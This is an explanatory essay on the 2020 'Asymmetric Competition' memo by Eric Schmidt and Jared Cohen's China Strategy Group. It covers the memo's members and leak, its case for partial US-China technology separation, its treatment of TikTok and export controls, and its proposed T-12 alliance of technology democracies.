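# The China Strategy Group and its 2020 memo "Asymmetric Competition"

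## Who was in the group and how its memo became public

The China Strategy Group was an informal working group on technology competition between the United States and China. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and Jared Cohen, a former State Department adviser who headed Google's Jigsaw unit, convened it in July 2020. Its only known product is a memo, "Asymmetric Competition: A Strategy for China & Technology". The group used "asymmetric" to describe a contest in which China plays by rules that democracies do not accept for themselves. The memo became public on January 26, 2021, six days after Joe Biden's inauguration, when Axios reported on it in *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021). Axios had obtained a copy and reported that the memo was circulating in the new administration.

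Most of Washington's many China memos are forgotten, but "Asymmetric Competition" stayed in view, partly because people from the technology industry put their names to the idea that the American and Chinese technology sectors would, and to some extent should, separate. The memo proposed a forum of advanced democracies, the T-12, to coordinate the response. It also stayed in view because Schmidt was then chairing a federal commission on artificial intelligence, and two of the group's members later joined the Biden administration.

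### The setting in 2020

By mid-2020, the United States and China had been in a trade war for two years. The United States had put 25% tariffs on many Chinese imports, and a "phase one" deal, in which China promised to buy more American goods, was going badly. China ended up 42% short of its commitment, according to an economist cited by Axios (2021). The two countries were also in conflict over technology. In 2019 the US government restricted what American suppliers could sell to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and in May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

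That same month the White House sent Congress a new "strategic approach" to China. In *New White House Strategy Document Offers Strong Rebuke of China*, the trade lawyers Brightbill, Capeloto and Teslik (2020) told their clients that it called for a "fundamental reevaluation" of the relationship and came amid heightened tension. In July, four months before the presidential election, the U.S. Senate held a hearing, *U.S.-China*, on how to win the economic competition. One witness came from the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank then run by Richard Fontaine, a member of Schmidt's group.

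Decoupling means deliberately cutting trade, investment and technology ties between the United States and China. In the Hoover Institution's podcast interview *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), Schmidt said that fully decoupling trade in goods would be "crazy", since it would raise American prices and hurt China too. He also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in semiconductors, and thought it should probably limit Chinese access to key chip technologies. The group took roughly the same position, opposing full decoupling but favoring some. It used the word "bifurcation" for a partial split into separate US-led and Chinese technology spheres. The group avoided the word "decoupling" altogether, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, though Axios summed up the proposal a week after the leak as "selective decoupling".

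Governments decouple in technology mainly through export controls, which forbid or license the sale of certain goods and know-how abroad. These work best on a choke-point technology, one with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. The usual example is the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet kind, and Chinese buyers have not been able to get them since 2019, as the textbook chapter *High Technology Competition* recounts. A product with dozens of makers can't be withheld this way, because buyers can go to another supplier.

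### Schmidt and Cohen before the group

Schmidt had once held the opposite view. He told the Hoover hosts that he first went to China for the computer company Sun Microsystems, which was helping to set up the country's internet. As Google's chief executive, he thought that having American internet companies in China would benefit both countries. Northrop (2022) reports in *The Bridge Builder*, a long profile for the magazine The Wire China, that Schmidt argued for staying on the mainland after a major cyberattack on Google in 2009 forced the company to decide whether to leave. He said later that he had believed it was better to stay "and help China to be more open". He lost the argument, and Google moved its Chinese operations to Hong Kong in 2010.

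Northrop says he changed his mind between 2018 and 2021, the years of the federal AI commission. The China Strategy Group dates from the middle of that period, so it looks more like a result of the change than its cause.

By 2020 Schmidt had also spent four years chairing the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on new technology, and had co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization that backs people and projects in science and technology. Accounts differ on whether he still had a post at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Axios called him a technical adviser there in January 2021, while Northrop writes that he had not been affiliated with the company since 2020. The difference matters little, because he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2022 and so had a large financial interest in the company either way.

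Cohen was 24 when Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, hired him onto the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Hillary Clinton kept him on when she succeeded Rice in 2009, and he worked with Alec Ross, her adviser for innovation, on bringing social media into diplomacy. In 2010 Ross and Cohen invited Schmidt and several Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to a dinner at the State Department. The Geneva Observer's *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance* treats that dinner as the start of a lasting bond between government and Silicon Valley. Cohen then left to run Google Ideas, Google's in-house think tank, which became Jigsaw and worked on global security problems. In 2013 he and Schmidt published a book, *The New Digital Age*, about how connection would change states and businesses. When they convened the group, they had been working together on and off for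 about ten years.

### The members

Axios counted 15 participants and named six. Northrop, who quotes a description of the group as an "ad hoc brain trust," names two more, Jason Matheny and Gary Rieschel. The Geneva Observer reported "a dozen" people, probably a round number.

| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Co-founder of Schmidt Futures; chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
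| Jared Cohen | Chief executive of Jigsaw |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Elizabeth Economy | China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations and Stanford's Hoover Institution |
| Alexandr Wang | Founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems |
| Marissa Giustina | Quantum electronic engineer at Google |
| Jason Matheny | Director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
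| Gary Rieschel | Founding managing partner of the venture capital firm Qiming Venture Partners |

None of these press accounts names the other seven people, and Schmidt's circle in Washington is too wide for guesses to be useful. Any description of the group's makeup is therefore based on about half of its members, quite possibly the more prominent half.

The participants wrote in their private capacities, according to Qu's *US-China tech war* and an editor's note that Axios added to its story after publication. This means that organizations such as Google and the Council on Foreign Relations did not endorse the text. The members still had interests, however. Three of the eight known members had a past or present tie to Google, and the group ranked search engines and app stores, both businesses in which Google is dominant, among the online services with both high commercial and high strategic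 value.

Some members also had financial ties to Chinese technology companies, which gave them something to lose from a hard break with China. Rieschel's firm had invested in many prominent ones. The watchdog Tech Transparency Project found that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million in 2019 into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio, Quartz reported. It is therefore too simple to describe the members as American firms arguing for protection from Chinese ones, though none of this shows that anyone slanted the memo to suit an investment.

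Some members of the China Strategy Group had worked for Republicans, but that does not show the group was balanced between the parties. Axios used the word "bipartisan" to describe the growing support for decoupling, and the label seems to be easily applied to the group as well. Cohen had served secretaries of state from both parties, and Fontaine had advised the Republican senator John McCain. Schmidt liked to point out that he had worked with the Obama, Trump and Biden White Houses, but he was also a well-known Democrat. He co-hosted a virtual fundraiser for Biden in September 2020, two months after the group began, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*. The project is a persistent critic of Schmidt, but the fundraiser is easy to check. A University of California San Diego working group on the same subject did present itself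 as bipartisan. Clark (2020), in *New U.S. Strategy Unveiled for a Smart Competition with China*, announced its report that November as a guide for the White House "transition teams", in the plural.

The participants varied less in occupation than in politics. The Geneva Observer describes them as technology leaders, academics, venture investors and policy analysts, and the eight whose names are known fit that description. None of the eight came from a chipmaker or a telephone company, although the memo dealt with chips and supply chains and Schmidt regarded 5G networks as the area where America had already fallen behind. None came from a trade union or a civil liberties organization either, although the group cited Chinese surveillance as one reason the competition was unfair. Some of the seven unnamed participants may have come from these fields. If not, nobody in the group represented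 the people who would have to build the new factories or live with the new security rules.

### From draft to leak

The group began work in July 2020, according to Qu and the Geneva Observer, and Northrop also dates the start to that summer. Qu quotes the group's stated purpose, to tackle "the most difficult questions regarding US competitiveness with China on technology". Northrop writes that the group aimed its strategy at the Biden administration, but Biden had not yet been elected that summer. Either the organizers were planning for a Biden victory, which would fit with Schmidt's fundraising, or Northrop assumed that the memo's eventual audience had been the intended one from the start.

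No press account gives a completion date for the memo. It was most likely finished in autumn 2020. That November, Cohen and Fontaine published a Foreign Affairs essay setting out the idea of an alliance of "techno-democracies", or democracies with advanced technology sectors, so at least that part of the group's thinking was ready for print by then. The memo could still have been revised until January.

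On January 26, Axios published a short report, mostly summary and quotations, which suggested that the memo's emphasis on working with other countries would fit the new administration's priorities. The South China Morning Post followed with a longer article for readers in Asia and asked Chinese scholars about the memo. Wang Yong of Peking University concluded that the United States was "a very unreliable supplier" of advanced technology and that China therefore needed to innovate independently. The Geneva Observer, which had also obtained the memo, focused on its implications for the international bodies based in Geneva.

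The memo was also one of many China strategies in circulation at the time. On February 2 the Axios newsletter listed a number of them under the heading "Let 100 strategies bloom". The State Department under Trump had produced a paper of more than 70 pages in November. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, had just published "The Longer Telegram" by an anonymous former official, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Japan were proposing a democratic technology alliance of their own. Axios gave Schmidt's group a single bullet point and did not name him. The new administration had not yet announced its China policy, which made it an obvious audience for anyone with a plan, so getting a document to "circulate" among its officials was less impressive than it sounds.

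How the memo reached reporters is unknown. The Geneva Observer put "leak" in quotation marks and suggested, without offering proof, that it might be a convenient way for Washington to gauge its allies' reactions. This is possible, since the T-12 would have needed those allies and a government can easily disown a private paper. But it would require an official to have handed over the memo, or at least to have wanted it out. A simpler explanation would be that a member of the group leaked it to get attention.

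Who wrote which parts of the memo is almost as unclear. Northrop's profile credits Schmidt and Cohen only with leading the report together. The best clue concerns the T-12. When asked in March 2021 about an alliance of democracies, Schmidt attributed the idea to "my friend Jared Cohen". The Foreign Affairs essay also suggests that it came from Cohen and that Fontaine contributed. Assigning the other topics based on members' careers, such as quantum computing to Giustina and the China analysis to Economy, would be guesswork.

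Axios does not name any official who had the memo or any office where it circulated. The Geneva Observer reports that Antony Blinken, the new secretary of state, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the T-12, and that Blinken used "elements of language from the paper" at his confirmation hearing. It does not make clear whether "the paper" means the memo or the magazine essay, which it had mentioned two sentences earlier. The essay had been on sale since November, so a nominee who talked about techno-democracies in January could have picked up the phrase there without seeing the memo.

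## What the memo said about China and what the US should do at home

### The argument for partial separation

The group started from the claim that the United States was losing its technological lead. China was "surging to overtake the United States in critical areas", its members wrote, and the Trump administration's policies had "done little to arrest America's eroding technological advantages". In the passages that Qu quotes, they also wrote that China was investing heavily to make key technologies at home and eventually displace American ones, but still depended on the United States and its allies in some important areas. That dependence matters because the United States can only withhold what China still has to buy.

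The group saw the asymmetry in corporate espionage, "illiberal surveillance" and a "blurry line" between the Chinese state and Chinese companies. The press accounts don't explain how each of these helps China, but the reasoning can be reconstructed. Stolen designs save a company years of research. A government that watches its citizens closely buys a lot of recognition software and gathers data to improve it. A presentation to Schmidt's federal AI commission called mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning", Northrop reports. And a government that can pressure its companies can put their technology to military use. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, makes this last point in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting demands to support the security services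 once Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, had disappeared from public view.

The complaints were familiar. *Compete, Contest, and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2020) had already described how China "systematically extracts" Western technology. Its list was more awkward for Washington because much of it was legal, which left prosecutors little they could do. The legal methods included mining open databases, investing in advanced companies, and making foreign firms hand over technology as a condition of doing business in China.

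The group did not expect China to change. "Beijing views these asymmetries as our problem, not theirs," its members wrote, and they concluded that America would have to adjust. Schmidt had once hoped that Google's presence would help open China up, but the published passages express no such hope.

From this the group concluded that some bifurcation, or disentangling, was "inevitable", because trends in both countries and many of Washington's own policy tools pushed that way. It also considered this "preferable", because the alternative, in Axios's summary, was a world in which China's non-democratic norms had "won". In September 2018, GZERO Media (2018) had reported Schmidt's prediction of a "bifurcation" into a Chinese-led internet and an American-led one. Two years later, his group had turned that prediction partly into a recommendation.

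The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. If American policy tools help make separation inevitable, separation is partly a choice, and its supporters have to defend it on its merits. The defense that Axios reports covers only two futures, partial separation or the triumph of Chinese norms. It leaves out a third, in which democracies keep trading with Chinese technology companies but regulate them strictly, much as Europe does with American platforms. The group did warn against "unnecessary and counterproductive levels of separation", so it may have disagreed with people who favor trade only about degree. But the published passages contain no measure of how much separation is too much.

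The group also wanted to out-compete China without setting off "escalatory cycles of confrontation, retaliation, or unintended conflict". That has proved difficult. In May 2026 NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign-policy committee, warned that both governments were still adding legal and regulatory tools to use against each other, including new Chinese ones to discourage foreign companies from moving their supply chains out of China. Cai and Wang (2025), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe American technology policy in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* as a kind of warfare whose core has survived changes of governing party. They count export controls, investment screening and technology alliances among its weapons. Washington presents most of these measures as defensive. If officials in Beijing see them as Cai and Wang do, even a limited separation will invite retaliation.

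### Choosing the battlegrounds

The United States cannot contest every technology, so the group proposed benchmarks for identifying the "technological battlegrounds", including whether a technology is a choke point and whether it poses a direct threat to national security. Qu reports that next-generation chips and gene editing would both qualify.

Chips easily pass both parts of the test, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones and armies need them. Gene editing is a stranger choice, because laboratories all over the world can buy the basic tools cheaply and no small set of suppliers could cut China off. It presumably qualified as a security threat because of biological weapons or the misuse of genetic data. The test can therefore help officials decide where to compete, but not how. The US can withhold chipmaking machines from China, but in gene editing it has to do better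 research than China or keep Chinese companies out of its own market.

Congress tried the second approach in December 2025 by passing the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies. By then Chinese companies had a large share of the industry. They run nearly a third of the world's clinical trials, up from 5% a decade ago, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*.

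China also controls choke points. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in motors and weapons. *Tech Edge* (2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says China "weaponized" that control in 2025. American officials using the group's test would therefore have to apply it to imports as well as exports, and would find that mines and refineries are among the most urgent battlegrounds.

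### Platforms and the example of TikTok

The group assessed platforms separately. Platforms are online services that other people and businesses depend on. The group rated each kind on strategic importance and commercial value. Search engines, social networks, mobile app stores and messaging apps scored high on both. Video games and e-commerce earn a lot of money but scored low on strategic importance.

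The press accounts of the memo do not mention TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, though Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business in August 2020, while the group was at work. The method is easy to apply to it. TikTok is a social network, so it belongs in the most sensitive part of the grid. Even so, the group would have advised against banning it except as a "last resort", since Beijing might retaliate in ways that only hurt the United States. It offered three alternatives:

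- **Conditional dependence.** Americans go on using the Chinese platform as long as it meets certain requirements. For TikTok these might include outside audits.
- **Negotiated concessions.** Washington bargains with the Chinese government, perhaps over the access that American platforms have in China.
- **Technical safeguards.** Engineers reduce the risk, for instance by storing American users' data where ByteDance's staff in China cannot reach it.

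Over the next five years the United States tried most of these measures, starting with a ban, the last resort. Trump issued a separate order in August 2020 that would have banned the app, but courts blocked it and Biden revoked it in June 2021. TikTok then began moving American users' data to servers run by the US software company Oracle, a technical safeguard of the kind the group had in mind. Congress was not satisfied, and in April 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had called TikTok a tool "ultimately within the control of the Chinese government", according to a memo from the American Foreign Policy Council. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly put off enforcing it.

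American and Chinese negotiators agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in Madrid in September 2025. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Politics* (2025) describes the app as by then a bargaining point alongside tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths. On January 22, 2026, a joint venture led by US investors took over TikTok's American business. Igor Khrestin reports in *America's uneven approach to China and technology is hurting our national security* that ByteDance kept just under 20% and still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing, while Oracle oversees American users' data.

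The settlement resembles the group's grid. ByteDance kept much of the moneymaking business, and the data, which has strategic value, went to an American company. But Beijing seems unlikely to have agreed to this if Congress had not first threatened a ban, which suggests that the group was too quick to treat bans and negotiation as alternatives. The deal also may not have removed the risk. Khrestin notes that experts called it a win for ByteDance and that it is unclear how much control the company or the Chinese government still has.

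The grid itself also has a problem. It measures how important a type of service is, not what a particular Chinese company could do with it. In October 2020 the legal scholar Robert Williams (2020) warned in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* that worries about such companies were "multidimensional" and could hardly be reduced to discrete security risks. An academic working group went further in the Tech, Law & Security Program's *Chinese Technology Platforms Operating in the United States*, counting threats to civil liberties alongside economic and security risks. Neither of the China Strategy Group's scales covers civil liberties, although banning a social network takes away a place where millions of Americans speak.

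### Rebuilding American strength

The remaining proposals were domestic. The group wanted a national center to analyze and forecast technology, so that officials would know where the country led and was falling behind. It proposed an "Intelligence Reserve Corps" of outside experts who would get security clearances in advance, so that agencies could call on them at short notice. It called for redesigning the executive branch to suit a "new era of technological statecraft". It wanted to make supply chains safer through investment at home and production in allied countries. It also wanted an education system that prepared researchers for jobs in industry, and it wanted to clear bottlenecks in immigration because fewer foreign scientists and engineers were staying.

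| Proposal | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Technology forecasting center | Senators introduced bills in 2022 and 2023 for an Office of Global Competition Analysis. Neither became law. |
| Intelligence Reserve Corps | Nobody created it. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time officers, a similar idea on a tiny scale. |
| Redesign of the executive branch | The CIA opened centers for China and for technology in 2021, and the State Department opened a cyberspace bureau in 2022. |
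| Domestic supply chains | The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for making and researching chips in the United States. |
| Science and education | The same act authorized large increases in science budgets. Congress then appropriated much less. |
| Immigration | The House voted in 2022 to exempt foreigners with science doctorates from green-card limits, but the final act left this out. In 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers. |

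Of the memo's domestic proposals, those for chip factories did best. Factories bring jobs to particular states, so members of Congress find them easy to support. A forecasting office has few natural supporters, and immigration divides the parties. But the new factories need the engineers whom the immigration proposals were supposed to bring in.

The resemblance between the memo and the CHIPS Act does not show that the memo led to the act. Senators introduced the first version of the chip subsidies in June 2020, a month before the group began work. Several other plans from that winter had the same general aims. CNAS, Fontaine's think tank, published its own national technology strategy, *Taking the Helm* (2021), two weeks before the memo leaked. In February, *Beat China* (2021), from the office of Republican Senator Tom Cotton, called for "targeted decoupling". The Biden administration settled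 on "invest, align, compete", and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) traces that formula's origins at length. An official could have picked up the same ideas from any of these plans.

The group complained of a "blurry line" between the Chinese state and Chinese companies, but some of its own proposals would bring the US government and private sector closer together, such as a standing corps of outside experts for the intelligence agencies and more pooling of public and private resources. The two systems still differ a great deal, since an American company can refuse a government request or fight it in court. But the US government has since moved closer to industry. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with CHIPS Act money.

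The group admitted that some of its aims conflicted. It wanted research environments that tolerate risk, because they encourage innovation, but it saw a trade-off with security and the danger of espionage, Axios reports. Washington has still not resolved this trade-off. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) propose that scientists themselves sort joint projects with China by security risk, with the highest level ruling a project out. They want this to replace "vague federal advisories" and the current general suspicion of all such work.

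### AI, chips and export controls

The press accounts contain little about semiconductors, AI or export controls, which have since dominated the technology contest. On semiconductors, they report only that next-generation chips were a battleground. Northrop writes that the memo covered AI, supply chains, platforms, governance and data localization (rules that keep data inside a country), but she describes no specific AI proposal. None of the accounts reports a proposal on export controls. The "tools at our disposal" that push toward bifurcation may well have included them, but that is a guess.

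Schmidt had called for staying two generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, went further in September 2022 at a conference of Schmidt's new nonprofit. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

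Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make advanced chips. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. These rules clearly used a choke point, but officials had their own reasons for them. Chhabra defends them mainly on military grounds. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also attributes them to fear of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

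The Biden administration tightened the export controls in 2023 and 2024. Trump has been more willing to trade them away, and they have become a bargaining point, much like TikTok. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case. Many in Congress want firmer limits. Before Trump's 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing* listed export controls among the main subjects of China bills from both parties.

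### How strong was China?

The memo's whole argument rested on the claim that China was about to overtake the United States in important technologies, and not everybody accepted it. A University of California San Diego working group of 28 members, including former officials, also wanted a new technology strategy. But in the 21st Century China Center's *Meeting the China Challenge*, published in November 2020, the group judged that the United States was in a stronger position than many people assumed. This difference matters in practice because a country that thinks it is losing will accept more damage to its own universities and companies to slow its rival.

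Schmidt was gloomier, though less so than the phrase "surging to overtake" suggests. In February 2021 he said the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to ANI's *Urgent need to counter China's growing tech dominance, says former Google CEO* (2021). The next month, on the Hoover Institution's podcast *The Pacific Century*, he stressed China's announced ambitions in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, synthetic biology and other fields. These ambitions are weak evidence of China's strength, since governments announce many plans that fail.

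The Chinese scholars Qu interviewed discussed how China would respond to American pressure, not who was ahead. Jing Vivian Zhan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong expected the pressure to make China spend more on science, recruit talent from abroad and improve its universities. Wang Yong also foresaw a push for independence. They were right about the direction. Technological self-reliance has been the top priority of China's economic strategy since late 2020, according to the China Leadership Monitor, which traces the shift to American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018 to 2020. This is uncomfortable for the group, because each use of a choke point gives China another reason to build its own supply.

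The sharpest published criticism was aimed at the final report that Schmidt's AI commission, the NSCAI, issued in March 2021. The NSCAI warned that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade. The memo rests on the same premise, so the criticism applies to it too. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities". He saw an "enduring lead" for the United States and doubted that AI would have a huge effect on security or the economy within ten years.

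Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, objected to the idea of a race. He said it made no sense to call China's uses of AI awful and then say that America was racing China, because "two people are running to the same thing". Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that the competition was about values and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use. This partly answers Sherman, since two countries can build the same technology for different purposes, but a government in a hurry to win may still neglect the safeguards that are supposed to set it apart.

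Later evidence partly supports both sides. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* found the two countries "neck-and-neck", with China clearly ahead in advanced batteries and electric vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists puts China first in research and development in 66 of 74 technology areas, though leading in research doesn't mean making the best products. CSIS points out that China still can't produce a certified jet engine or compete in high-end machine tools. In March 2025 the Task Force on U.S.-China Policy, the body behind the San Diego group, stressed that many of China's domestic problems were self-inflicted.

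China has moved closer to the US in AI but has not overtaken it. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain part of China's progress. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. If distillation explains much of China's progress, that supports the group's complaint about unequal rules. It also weakens the group's claim that China was about to take the lead, because a company that distills a rival's model depends on the rival to build a stronger model first.

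Ding has so far been right about the American lead, but his doubt that AI would matter much within a decade looks much weaker now. The NSCAI's ten-year period also doesn't end until 2031. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against judging the contest only by current American strengths in AI, since China has its own advantages that may matter more as the technology spreads.

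## The memo's plan for an alliance of technology democracies

Withholding a technology from China usually takes more than one government. An American ban on selling chipmaking machines achieves little if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling theirs. The China Strategy Group addressed this problem in the part of its memo called "Structures for the Future". The Geneva Observer quotes the group's admission that the United States "cannot advance this agenda alone". The group said the country lacked some of the resources and technology it needed, and that "a unilateral approach alienates as much as attracts other countries".

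In the dispute over Huawei, the Trump administration pressed allies to keep the company out of their 5G networks and threatened to stop sharing some intelligence with those that refused. Many governments resisted anyway, because no other company sold a complete network as cheaply.

The group also thought that allies had nowhere to settle such disputes, because there was "no mechanism at the global level" for advanced democracies to coordinate strategy with one another and with their technology companies. That was broadly true. The G7 leaves out South Korea, the G20 includes China and Russia, and NATO deals mainly with European security. But some narrower efforts had begun. Britain was promoting a "D-10" of ten democracies, partly to find alternatives to Huawei, and the G7 countries had led the founding of a Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in June 2020.

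### The T-12

The group's main proposal was the T-12, an alliance of technology democracies. Its members would work together on technology, promote common norms for its use and protect the areas where they were ahead. It would be permanent but informal, with no secretariat and no mutual defense pact. The shortlist had ten countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea, Finland and Sweden. The group also called India, Israel and Australia "logical candidates", which would make 13 members, one more than the name suggests.

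Most of this plan was already public. Cohen and Fontaine had proposed a T-12 in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, a Foreign Affairs essay that came out on October 13, 2020, more than three months before the memo leaked. The essay also ran in the magazine's November issue, so some accounts give a later date. The memo and the essay both reject a "secretariat-laden international organization", so either the group borrowed the phrase from the essay or the same people wrote both passages.

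Eight days after the essay appeared, CNAS (2020), the think tank that Fontaine ran, recommended a technology alliance with a different membership. Only seven countries are on all three lists: the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Canada and South Korea.

| | Cohen and Fontaine's essay | CNAS plan | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Member | Member | Candidate |
| Finland and Sweden | Members | Not core members | Members |
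| India and Israel | Members | Not core members | Candidates |
| Netherlands | Possible later member | Member | Member |
| Italy | Possible later member | Member | Not on the shortlist |
| European Union | Left out on purpose | Member | Not on the shortlist |
| Taiwan | Possible later member | Not a core member | Not on the shortlist |

Moving the Netherlands up was a clear improvement, because ASML's machines are the democracies' best choke point. Leaving out the European Union was riskier. Cohen and Fontaine wanted to avoid the complexity of including it, but the EU negotiates trade and writes data protection law for its members, so France and Germany could not have promised much on either subject by themselves. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its absence is easier to understand because many of the proposed members do not recognize it as a state.

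The essay gives a fuller agenda than the published parts of the memo. Cohen and Fontaine wanted the T-12 to begin by sharing information, for instance by comparing assessments of Chinese 5G equipment and auditing cross-border supply chains. It would then set standards for the use of new technologies, perhaps starting with facial recognition. Harder projects would come later, including joint export controls on chipmaking equipment and a consortium to move chip production out of China. They hoped for about 20 members within five years.

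"Asymmetric Competition" bases its case for an informal group on the G7, which grew out of a 1973 meeting of four finance ministers in the White House library. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the group, by then the G8, made commitments that led to hardened cockpit doors on airliners and the screening of cargo containers. This shows that a group without a secretariat can get things done. But those governments had just seen a common threat, and few of them had competing commercial interests in the security measures, whereas the proposed members of the T-12 are rivals in chips and telecommunications.

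### The finance corporation, trust zones and standards agency

The memo also proposed three other institutions. Least is known about the "International Technology Finance Corporation". Axios mentions only its name, and no press account gives its members, budget or exact task. The best clue to its purpose is the essay's suggestion that the T-12 could start a joint fund to offer loans and loan guarantees to developing countries that want trusted 5G equipment. Such a fund would have addressed the main reason for buying from Huawei, its low price.

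The United States already had a national body of this general kind, the US International Development Finance Corporation. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), Congress created it in 2018 in response to China's Belt and Road Initiative, which had put more than a trillion dollars into infrastructure around the world. The corporation uses loans, guarantees, equity and insurance to draw private investment into poorer countries. An international version would presumably have pooled allied money for technology. The Atlantic Council's *Financing the Future of Connectivity* (2026) still calls for an explicit mandate for the American corporation to close the digital divide, and for more work with allies.

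A trust zone was to be a group of countries that could safely integrate their technology. The Geneva Observer gives the example of a zone that excludes countries using Huawei equipment, and calls the idea controversial. One reason is that such a rule, applied strictly, would have excluded Germany, even though it was on the group's shortlist for the T-12. In early 2021, German phone companies relied heavily on Huawei for their mobile networks.

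To join, the German government would have had to make those companies replace thousands of antennas, probably with equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. It would also have risked retaliation from China. In December 2019 China's ambassador in Berlin had warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, and had mentioned the German cars sold in China.

If Germany had stayed out of a zone, it would have had worse access to whatever the members shared. The published passages do not specify what that would be, but chips, data and research are likely candidates. The zone would have excluded the country where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, and so would have lost part of the choke point that the group wanted to use.

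Germany later took a middle course. In July 2024 phone companies agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace Chinese management software in the antenna networks by the end of 2029. Much of the other equipment could stay. A trust zone based on assessing parts of networks in this way would be more practical than one based on assessing whole countries, though it would need inspectors and take time.

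The standards agency was the least exclusive of the four proposals. The group imagined a permanent international body with "broadly inclusive membership" that would develop "a common values platform on technology", identify important new standards and help countries write laws and build up their regulators. It might grow out of the T-12. The group compared it to the OECD, which then had 37 members, mostly rich democracies, and to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which has more than 190, including China. The choice between these models would decide whether China had a vote.

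### Objections to a technology bloc

A senior Western diplomat who had worked in Geneva told The Geneva Observer that the T-12 might "totally lack legitimacy" unless it was informal. The group had proposed an informal T-12, which largely meets this objection. The doubt applies more strongly to the trust zones and the standards agency, which would need formal rules. If a dozen countries settled the "common values" before inviting everyone else, the later members would have good reason to feel that they were signing an agreement others had written.

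Webster and Sherman (2021), in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, objected to dividing technology among political blocs. They argued that building separate networks would mean duplicating very complex supply chains at great expense, and that cyberattacks would still cross between them. They also thought that countries that depend on each other have a reason not to cripple each other's infrastructure. They saw some merit in efforts such as the D-10, but thought these could easily turn into "diplomatic busywork". They wanted the United States to start at home with a federal privacy law, and to restrict scientific exchange with China only in narrow areas that affect security.

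Their point about cost is strong, and the German case supports it. Later events have weakened the argument about restraint. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water and transport systems to prepare for possible attacks in a crisis, although the two economies were still closely tied. Trade did not stop these preparations, though it may make Beijing less willing to use the access.

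The essay's T-12 would also not have required a second internet. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called on techno-democracies to cooperate to keep the internet open. Meta has an obvious interest in an open internet, but his argument shows that a club of democracies is compatible with a global internet. Trust zones are harder to defend against Webster and Sherman, because the zones are meant to separate those inside from those outside.

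Some of the proposed members might not live up to the label of techno-democracy. Cohen and Fontaine saw part of this problem when they mentioned that Europeans might use the T-12 to complain about NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone surveillance tools to autocracies. But a forum for complaints is a weak answer when the company's home country is a founding member. India would have raised similar questions, because its authorities often shut down the internet during protests. A serious alliance of techno-democracies would need conditions for its members as well as for China, and the published passages of the memo have none.

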